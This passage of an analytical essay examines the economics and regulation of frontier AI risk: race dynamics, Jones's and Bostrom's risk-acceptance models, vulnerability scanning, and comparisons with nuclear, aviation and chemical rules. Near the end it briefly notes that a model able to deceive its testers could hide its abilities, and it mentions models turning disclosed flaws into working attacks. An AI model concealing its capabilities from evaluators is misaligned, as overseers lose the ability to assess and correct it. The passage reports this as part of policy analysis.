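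Restraint also depends on whether rivals can see each other's progress. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways to verify each other's pace, because each will accelerate if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest AI, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival responds. This matters for the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would widen the gap between what labs have and what their rivals can see, and would leave outsiders exposed to models in internal use,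 as Hugging Face was.

### The careful winner

The argument so far assumes that the risk is the same whichever player wins. Labs dispute this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong, so the odds are not fixed. In the earlier essay, Amodei warned that declining to build the technology might leave it to authoritarian powers. If a careful winner really is safer, the risk of catastrophe no longer cancels out when a developer compares winning with losing.

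It comes back in a way that makes the race worse. In Tan's model, a player who expects to be safer than its rival gains an extra reason to lead, worth D multiplied by the difference between their chances of success. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". In the running example, suppose a lab believes that its own chance of success is 90% and its rival's is 85%. The premium is

5% × $1.8 trillion = $90 billion,

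which is the entire cost of deployment. The lab would be willing to deploy an AGI worth nothing, purely to stop the rival from going first. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the stronger this reason becomes.

The lab may be right. If the rival is certain to go ahead and is more dangerous, the careful lab provides an enormous external benefit by getting there first, because it cuts everybody's risk from 15% to 10%. But two labs can both believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it raises the careful lab's own risk by five percentage points, the lab's advantage is gone. The careful lab's presence may also make the rival hurry.

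A lab with so much to gain is also a poor judge of its own carefulness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive was proposing how to regulate the industry. Amodei's proposal would partly address this by giving independent evaluators the same access to a lab's systems as its employees have. Evaluators who could compare several labs could test a lab's claim to be safer than its rivals, but they would find it harder to establish what a rival would do if that lab stopped.

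### Outside cost, ignorance or both

Barnett's comment links each diagnosis to a different policy. If the problem is an externality, the remedy could be a tax on AI development or regulation with a similar effect. If the problem is ignorance, the remedy looks more like research into how AI will develop and affect the world.

Research alone might not stop the invented lab from taking a risk that is too high for the country. The lab's owners and staff will accept any risk below about 2.4%, while the country's limit is 1 in 57,000. Suppose researchers discover the true risk and everyone believes them. If it is 5%, the lab stops voluntarily, and Barnett is right that the only problem was a lack of knowledge. If it is 0.5%, the lab knowingly goes ahead, and Americans bear an expected loss of $17 trillion for a model that brings the lab and its users $60 billion. More research would not change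 that decision, but a tax, a liability that the lab could pay, or a prohibition might.

Charging for the risk without understanding it is no better. A regulator who can't tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.005% risk could set the tax a hundred times too high or too low.

The two problems also make each other worse. A lab that studies the dangers of AI pays for the research but shares the benefit with its rivals and the public, so it will do less of this research than the public would want. If it finds something alarming about its own model, publishing that may reduce its sales. The externality therefore causes some of the ignorance, which will persist as long as labs can choose what to investigate and disclose.

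The evidence favours treating AI risk as both. Governments would then have to make labs produce evidence about a model before training or using it further, and let someone other than the lab decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The staged approval that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed would do this. But if a rival abroad is ready to go ahead, a refusal at home may change only who deploys first, unless each government can check what the other's labs are building.

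## Do the benefits to the public cancel the risk?

Barnett was right that AI also has positive externalities. If a model helps find a cure, patients benefit even if they have never paid for a chatbot. Faster economic growth could raise the wages of people who never use AI. Labs can't charge for all of these benefits, so by Pigou's reasoning they may provide too little of them. These benefits should be weighed against the risk, and they could outweigh it.

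### Finding flaws and fixing them

Software security is one example. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, Mozilla used Claude Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing to find and fix 271 security flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Firefox is free, so its users became safer without paying Anthropic or anyone else.

Anthropic has also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and most commercial products include. Progress there has been much slower. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 suspected flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, about one for every eight reports.

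Even that may be too generous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, 15 more than in September. Garrity had found a similar mismatch earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), and could not reconcile the figures.

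Each report gives the maintainers, who are often volunteers, more work. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and he had confirmed six as minor. Anthropic's model also tends to overrate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that the model rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3% of the same flaws as serious. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

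Anthropic bears part of this burden. It has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort the reports, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* (2026). It has also released a scanner that maintainers can run themselves, though they then have to check the results.

The flaws existed before anyone scanned for them, so the public is probably better off with the reports than without them. But a report protects nobody until someone fixes the flaw and users install the fix, and attackers can use similar models in the meantime. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites an Anthropic test in which the model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. The number of flaws fixed is a better measure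 of the public benefit than the number found.

### What risk would growth and longer lives justify?

AI might eventually do far more for the public by raising incomes and curing diseases. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for those benefits.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Jones measures the well-being of a person who consumes c a year as

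u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Average American consumption today counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. The higher γ is, the faster extra money loses its value. Jones sets the constant ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

The average American then scores 6. Doubling their consumption raises the score to 6.5, and no further increase can raise it to 7. Someone living on a quarter of the American average scores 3, so poorer people have more to gain from growth and more reason to gamble on it. If γ is 1, the formula becomes 6 + log c, which has no upper limit.

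Jones first supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and society should stop when it is worth ten times as much. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, by which time the total extinction risk is 33% and people, if they survive, are 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and society shouldn't run the AI at all.

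In a second version, society faces the whole risk once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year. For γ = 2, total well-being over time is

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325

With 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342

With 10% growth and half the death rate: 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.

The 0.02 is the discount rate plus the death rate, and the larger figures in the second terms also include growth. Society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or about 5%, for growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

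Lower mortality makes so much difference because it adds years of life, whereas growth can only slightly improve years that already score 6 out of a possible 7. Halving the death rate raises a person's discounted life expectancy from 50 years to about 67, and each extra year is worth nearly the full 7. Lower mortality also offsets the extinction risk directly, since both change people's chances of being alive.

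Jones's limits for the one-time risk are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For γ of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. This finding is more robust than the high limits, which require AI to double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and are sensitive to how the model treats the future. When Jones discounts the future much less, the limit for unlimited wealth alone with γ at 2 falls from 7% to 3%, but the limit for unlimited wealth plus the lower death rate rises from 30% to 91%, because so many more years are at stake. The blogger harsimony (2024) obtained limits from 8% to 52% in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* by changing how much a larger population counts.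 These limits vary too much for a government to use them to decide what risk to allow.

Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would consider extinction worse because nobody would be left to recover. And the calculation omits the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

### Why a good gamble may still need a safety budget

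Suppose a lab's work brings outsiders $50 billion of benefits and $50 billion of expected harm. If a regulator lets the two cancel, the lab owes nothing, and it has no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a precaution that would halve the harm. If the regulator instead pays the lab for the benefits and charges it for the expected harm, the lab still owes nothing on balance at first, but it now has a reason to take the precaution, because doing so reduces the charge by $25 billion.

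In the 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend on reducing the danger. The rule is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the extinction risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, it is $10 million divided by $56,000, or about 180. With low values for the other two,

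0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

That is about $500 billion a year for the United States. Jones's full model gives 15.8% of GDP, or $4.6 trillion a year, mainly because it assumes spending is much more effective. Jones assumes that a country could eliminate half of a 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. At the recommended level, η is about 0.27 instead of 0.01. Ten years of this spending would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

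Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, without counting future generations. But it was zero in a third of the simulations.

Optimal spending on safety is zero when safety work achieves too little or the initial risk is too small. In the baseline, the first dollar spent produces about three dollars of benefit. If safety work were one-fifth as effective, or the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would produce less than a dollar of benefit. Jones assumed these values rather than measuring them, so the simulations show how optimal spending varies with the assumptions, but not how likely each result is.

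It is hard to imagine what $4.6 trillion a year of safety research would consist of, but Jones's comparison with Covid-19 suggests that safety spending could also include income lost by developing AI more slowly. Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% during the pandemic and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by cutting back economic activity.

### The case for people alive today

If AI would save lives, developing it more slowly would also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

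In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

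This compares launching immediately with never launching. Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while research makes AI safer. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the research saves more expected life than people lose by dying in that year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the initial risk is 50%, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about nine years and a launch at a risk of 19%. If the initial risk is 20%, the best delay is only eight months. The best delay is usually longer if people care less about the distant future, or value their thousandth year less than their fortieth.

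Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of the later models, the best choice is therefore a pause of months or a few years between building superintelligence and deploying it widely. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he warns that a badly run pause could push development towards militaries or less careful countries.

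The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work had put at the centre of the debate. Including them would favour waiting, because a delay of a few years is a small loss compared with the entire future that humanity would lose through extinction. Bostrom deliberately set them aside for later work. A reply to critics in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defended the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible view.

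Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. If he is right, launching the AI for their own good would be paternalism, and Bostrom does not discuss whether they would have to consent. Researchers can use surveys to investigate what risk people would accept, but they can't determine it from an average lifespan.

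An average also doesn't show who lives and who dies. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Under the simplest model, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would then be worthwhile as long as the other 4% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom's fuller models give more cautious results, and Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. The old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

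The argument for speed also weakens if medicine can progress without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would be cut by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. Less powerful AI might help achieve that cut.

### When the gamble is repeated

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, said that 2% might be acceptable. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that this was not a forecast. Aaronson's separate forecast was also about 2% for the AI race playing a central part in human extinction, with a similar or higher chance of it playing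 a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses the term more broadly, for the risk of extinction that a person would accept from AI, and warns against applying it to one release at a time. If 2% is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every rival's model too. Häggström notes that extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases. If each release carries a separate 2% risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them is

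0.98³⁵ = 49%.

To keep the total risk of 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the labs' whole approach to safety has a fatal flaw, and that the first release would reveal it. Surviving that release would make the later ones look safer, and the total risk would stay at 2%. But early models may be harmless only because they are weak, in which case surviving them is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

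Repetition matters even more for the large gambles in Jones's model. A society that accepted a 29% risk twice would have about an even chance of surviving. A limit on risk therefore has to cover all the labs and all their models over some period, and no lab can guarantee that by itself.

### Who gains and who loses

Even if AI's total benefits exceed its total harms, some people may lose. A change passes the loosest test that economists use, the Kaldor-Hicks test, if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. A stricter test requires the winners to actually compensate them. The strictest requires that nobody be worse off by their own judgement. If somebody is also better off, the change is called a Pareto improvement.

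Glasswing probably passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, since safer software is worth a lot to a great many people. The help Anthropic gives maintainers is partial compensation, but a maintainer is still worse off if false alarms take up more time than the help is worth.

The same can happen when everyone faces the same risk. Imagine a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of giving everyone 20 more years. A person with 10 years left can then expect

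70% × 30 = 21 years,

while a person with 60 years left can expect

70% × 80 = 56 years.

The older person gains 11 years and the younger one loses 4. If there are equal numbers of each, the average rises by 3.5 years, so the launch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if every year counts equally. The test doesn't require the old to compensate the young. The old would have to pay any compensation before the launch, and a young person who wouldn't give up four years for any amount of money would still be worse off.

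A favourable sum therefore satisfies only the Kaldor–Hicks test, unless the gains are so large and so widely shared that nobody loses. Bostrom's figures come close to meeting this condition. If success gave everyone another 1,400 years, every person alive, including newborn babies, could expect to live longer even at a 10% risk. But for nobody to lose, the treatments would have to reach people who can't afford them, and everyone would have to agree that a longer expected life was worth the danger. If Häggström is right about what most people want, many would judge themselves worse off from the moment of the launch, even if it later succeeded.

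## How do other risky industries treat the people they endanger?

Even if a technology does more good than harm overall, governments still have to decide how much danger a company may impose on the people who would lose by it. They have done this for reactors, airliners, medicines and chemical plants with a mix of numerical limits and rules about who must approve the risk and who must be told about it.

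### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much danger Americans accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefits of activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose as from those imposed on them.

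Starr assumed that society had settled, by trial and error, on risks it found acceptable. But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't prevent it. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable. Their participants in Oregon thought that many existing risks were too high. They tolerated more risk from activities that were voluntary, familiar or within their control. Voluntary risks are usually familiar and controllable too, so choice alone may not explain Starr's factor of 1,000.

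*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 survey with 83 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the 30 activities had hardly changed, and how much dread a risk inspires and how poorly people understand it still explained most of the ranking. Participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill far more people. Involuntary exposure and lack of control contributed more to dread than they had in 1978.

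An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, unfamiliar, poorly understood and beyond the victims' control. People would therefore probably tolerate the risk of one much less than the risk of road accidents, even if the expected number of deaths were the same.

### How much risk may a company impose?

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates safety at work, including dangers to the public. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives guidelines under which a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is normally unacceptable for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000, so HSE allows ten times as much risk to people who take a dangerous job. That ratio is far smaller than Starr's. HSE regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the upper limit, the company must reduce the risk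 as far as is reasonably practicable.

HSE weighs costs against benefits mainly in the middle and lower ranges of risk. The upper limit is there for fairness, and benefits to other people don't normally justify exceeding it. A project could therefore pass the Kaldor–Hicks test and still exceed HSE's limit.

HSE has a separate guideline for accidents that kill many people at once. An industrial site should not have more than a 1-in-5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and fuel plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks from these plants, and ministers judged them barely tolerable.

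The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares reactors with the other dangers people face. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an official history published in 2025, describes the two goals it adopted in 1986:

- For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents.
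- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other causes of cancer.

If 1 in 2,000 people die in accidents each year, the first goal works out to 1 in 2 million per year. The Commission also proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. For a fleet of about 100 reactors, that is a yearly chance of up to 1 in 10,000.

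The goals are not a sole basis for licensing a plant. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase that Congress left the regulator to interpret. In 1980 the regulator's advisory committee also proposed giving extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as

1,000^1.2 ≈ 4,000 deaths.

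The final goals left this out. Under the same formula, the death of all eight billion people would count about 96 times as much as eight billion separate deaths, even without counting future generations.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

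### Numerical limits for AI

Computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, reasons in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) that if people accept a 1-in-10-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch writes in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would require developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold.

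Russell's starting point is stricter than the nuclear industry's targets. The NRC's trial goals of 1983 allowed a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a large core melt at each reactor, because regulators expected most of the protection to come from containing the radiation. But AI labs would fail even a much looser standard than Russell's. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%. Spread over ten years, that is about 1% a year, a million times the looser of Russell's limits.

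Other people's limits are much higher. Aaronson's 2% limit covers the whole development of AI and takes into account the chance that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Häggström calculates that even a one-in-a-million chance of a model killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, but doubts that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can settle the matter. Häggström gives no exact limit, saying only that it is far below the current risk, which Häggström puts at 10% or more.

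Borrowing a limit from another industry doesn't settle the matter either, because HSE's two guidelines give very different answers. If a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk to each person were the only test, a lab could impose that chance of extinction, which is an average of 800,000 deaths a year. The guideline for large accidents is stricter. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is

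1/5,000 × 50/8 billion = 1 in 800 billion a year.

HSE meant that guideline for industrial sites and has not applied it to extinction. But the two answers differ by a factor of 80 million, so before choosing a number, a government would have to decide whether it was protecting each person or humanity as a whole.

Labs mostly use capability thresholds instead. For example, OpenAI's first safety framework rated models from low to critical in four areas, including hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction. Such a rating describes what a model can do, and the lab then has to judge how likely that is to kill someone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

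### Permission before exposure

An American company needs a licence before it can operate a nuclear plant. Regulators began issuing these licences long before 1975, when a method for calculating the risk first became available. They assumed that serious accidents would happen, required strong containment and favoured sites away from cities. Uncertainty about the probability of an AI catastrophe is therefore a poor reason not to require a licence for AI. But an AI regulator would have fewer safeguards to rely on, because living far from a data centre does not protect people from a model that can use the internet.

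A licence also depends on how honestly people look for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and experts overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while formal procedures continued.

A government agency must certify each aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer has to document its software from the requirements through to the tests, so that inspectors can trace each step. This process has made flying very safe, but inspectors rely on the company for much of what they know. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees carry out part of the certification of the 737 MAX. A flight-control system that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.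 Regulators could ground every 737 MAX in the world, but they couldn't do the same with an AI model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Medicine comes closest to asking everyone it endangers for consent. A company usually tests a new drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then hundreds or thousands. A regulator and an ethics committee review the plans, and researchers must tell the volunteers about the known risks and let them leave at any time. In 2006, researchers in London gave a new antibody to six healthy men within little more than an hour. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Regulators now expect researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

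The London trial went badly wrong, but it harmed only people who had agreed to take part. OpenAI's hacking test in July harmed a company that didn't know the test was happening.

### The right to know, and research that could escape

In December 1984, gas from an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. Companies must tell state and local officials which dangerous chemicals they store and in what amounts, and residents can ask to see the records. Many factories must also report each year how much they release into the environment. The Act does not give residents a veto over the storage or release of these chemicals.

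Information can also fail to reach people. In 2013 a fertiliser store exploded in West, Texas, and killed 15 people, most of them emergency workers. The company had told state officials that it kept up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate there, but many people in the town didn't understand the danger. Access can also be limited for security. In 1999 Congress restricted access to companies' worst-case accident scenarios because terrorists might use them, though people can still read them in government reading rooms. A similar arrangement might suit AI test results that would help criminals misuse a model.

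British officials also had to decide whether discussing nuclear risk publicly would do more harm than good. Some people thought it would only provoke objections to things nobody was worried about. HSE replied that many people were already worried, and in 1988 it published a comparison of nuclear risks with other risks because it thought the public ought to have an accurate account.

Dangerous biological research resembles AI more closely, since an engineered virus could spread far beyond the people who made it. In 2011 two research teams altered bird flu so it could pass between ferrets through the air. An American advisory board examined the work only when the scientists were ready to publish, after they had made the viruses. From 2017 the US health department reviewed the riskiest proposals before funding them, but it didn't publish the reviewers' names. In May 2025 a presidential order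 suspended federal funding for such research until officials wrote stricter rules.

In the United States, review has applied mainly to research that receives federal money. A private company using its own money could avoid much of it, and frontier labs are private companies.

### Two bets with everyone's life

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, calculated that this was almost certainly impossible, because burning air would lose energy faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. Just before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered colleagues a bet on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world, as The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts.

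The people who judged the risk were all working on the bomb. Häggström notes that the physicists' report ended by calling for more work, and compares this with OpenAI's similar words about GPT-4. But the report is dated 1946, after the test, so it doesn't show that anyone ignored its call for more work. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the odds of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. The novelist Pearl Buck published that figure in 1959, and Bethe insisted that the real chance had been zero. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

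The army didn't tell the public about the risks. It told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded, and it didn't warn people nearby about the fallout, which was a much more likely danger than the atmosphere catching fire. Congress didn't make New Mexicans exposed to the fallout eligible for federal compensation until 2025.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, wants AI companies to calculate risk as physicists did before the Trinity test. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90% probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. But Bethe could base his calculations on measured reaction rates and well-tested laws of physics. No comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do, so any such figure for AI depends much more on its author's assumptions.

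In 1999, critics feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create strangelets, a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director appointed four physicists to investigate. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider. The four physicists concluded that theory ruled out a disaster, and pointed out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The laboratory published their report before the collider started.

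A second group, working at the European laboratory CERN, used similar evidence to put the risk below 1 in 50 million. The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a risk of that size would still mean 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive. He calculated that the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 1,000 trillion to match ordinary policy on radiation. The 1 in 50 million figure was an upper limit, and the theoretical arguments suggested the true risk was far lower, but nobody had decided in advance how low the limit needed to be.

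CERN faced similar fears about its Large Hadron Collider, including that it might create tiny black holes. Cosmic rays were weaker evidence of safety here, because anything they created would probably fly straight through the Earth, while a black hole from the collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore looked at very dense stars, which would have trapped such black holes but still exist. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report worked at CERN, but a committee of outside scientists endorsed it. CERN published the report with a summary for the public. An American court dismissed a lawsuit against the project for lack of jurisdiction.

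The public learned far more about the colliders than about Trinity, but had no vote on either. In both cases, people with a stake in the project also made the main assessment. That matters even if they are honest, because experts can overlook an error they share. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that when a calculation gives a tiny risk, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than its result. American bomb designers expected a 1954 test in the Pacific to yield about 5 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

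### Where AI is ordinary and where it differs

| Activity | Who is exposed | Is the probability known? | Can they leave? | Prior approval | Duty to disclose | Can the harm be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant | Neighbours and people downwind | Estimated | Yes, at a cost | Licence | Yes, with security exceptions | Contamination can last decades |
| Airliner | Mostly passengers and crew | Yes, from a long record | Yes, by not flying | Certificate | Yes, to regulators | Regulators can ground the fleet |
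| Medicine trial | Volunteers | Partly, from earlier tests | Yes | Regulator and ethics committee | Yes, to each volunteer | Researchers can stop, but injuries may last |
| Chemical plant | Workers and neighbours | Roughly | Yes, at a cost | Varies | Yes, to officials and residents | Partly |
| Dangerous biology | Possibly everyone | Poorly | No | Mainly for publicly funded work | Limited | Not once a disease spreads |
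| Trinity | Everyone, if the fear was right | Calculated from theory | No | The government's own decision | None | No |
| Colliders | Everyone, if the fear was right | Limited by theory and astronomy | No | The laboratories and their funders | Reports published voluntarily | No |
| Frontier AI | Users and possibly everyone | Not for catastrophe | No | No general licence, though governments test some models | Partial | Only while someone controls every copy |

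As in other risky industries, a company that develops frontier AI earns the profit while outsiders bear much of the harm. Chemical firms once had the same reasons to spend too little on safety, and governments regulated them before the firms agreed on the exact odds of harm.

The strictest rules in the table protect passengers and volunteers, who are also the people most able to refuse. This is partly because the rules followed disasters. American drug law became much stricter in 1962 after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and the nuclear goals followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Regulators could learn something similar about smaller AI accidents from the attack on Hugging Face. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and nobody could write better rules after an extinction.

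Engineers also decide what a reactor or an aircraft is supposed to do before they build it, so an inspector has a specification to check it against. Labs discover many of a model's abilities after training. Häggström points out that people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release, and that a model capable of deceiving its testers could hide what it can do. So a certificate issued just before release could miss some abilities, and it would come too late to prevent accidents during testing, like the attack on Hugging Face.

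The speed of AI development adds to the problem. The final nuclear safety goals came seven years after Three Mile Island, but reactors run for decades, so the goals could still apply to existing plants. AI labs replace their best models within months. A regulator that approved each model at the pace of nuclear licensing would always be studying an old one. It could instead license the company and its methods, with a new review whenever a training run went well beyond the previous one.

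### Does openness pay?

Kierans and colleagues argue that labs would benefit from being more open about their risks, because good records help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear sector, which found that well-documented safety management can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They also point out that voluntary standards can matter in American courts. In 1932, a court held a tugboat company liable for not having a working radio, even though most tugboats didn't have one, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could have saved.

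This is a good argument for a careful lab to keep records, but a weaker one for a careless lab, because records can also help the other side in a lawsuit. OpenAI's account of its June alarm, for example, shows that staff noticed a problem and advised that the test could continue. A lawyer for Hugging Face could use that against OpenAI.

In the chemical industry, publishing figures on toxic releases probably helped people living nearby, partly because it hurt the companies financially. When the first American figures appeared in 1989, the listed companies that had reported releases lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value that day, according to the economist James Hamilton. Reported releases fell by nearly half over the following decade, although some of that drop reflected changes in how companies counted.

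Much of the evidence in *Catastrophic Liability* also comes from industries where the law requires every competitor to keep records and submit to inspection. An aircraft manufacturer that documents its software doesn't lose customers to a rival that refuses to, but an AI lab that voluntarily published an alarming test result might. Kierans and colleagues accept that secrecy can bring short-term advantages but argue that openness is better for companies in the long run. That argument won't persuade a lab that thinks the next two years will decide who wins the race.

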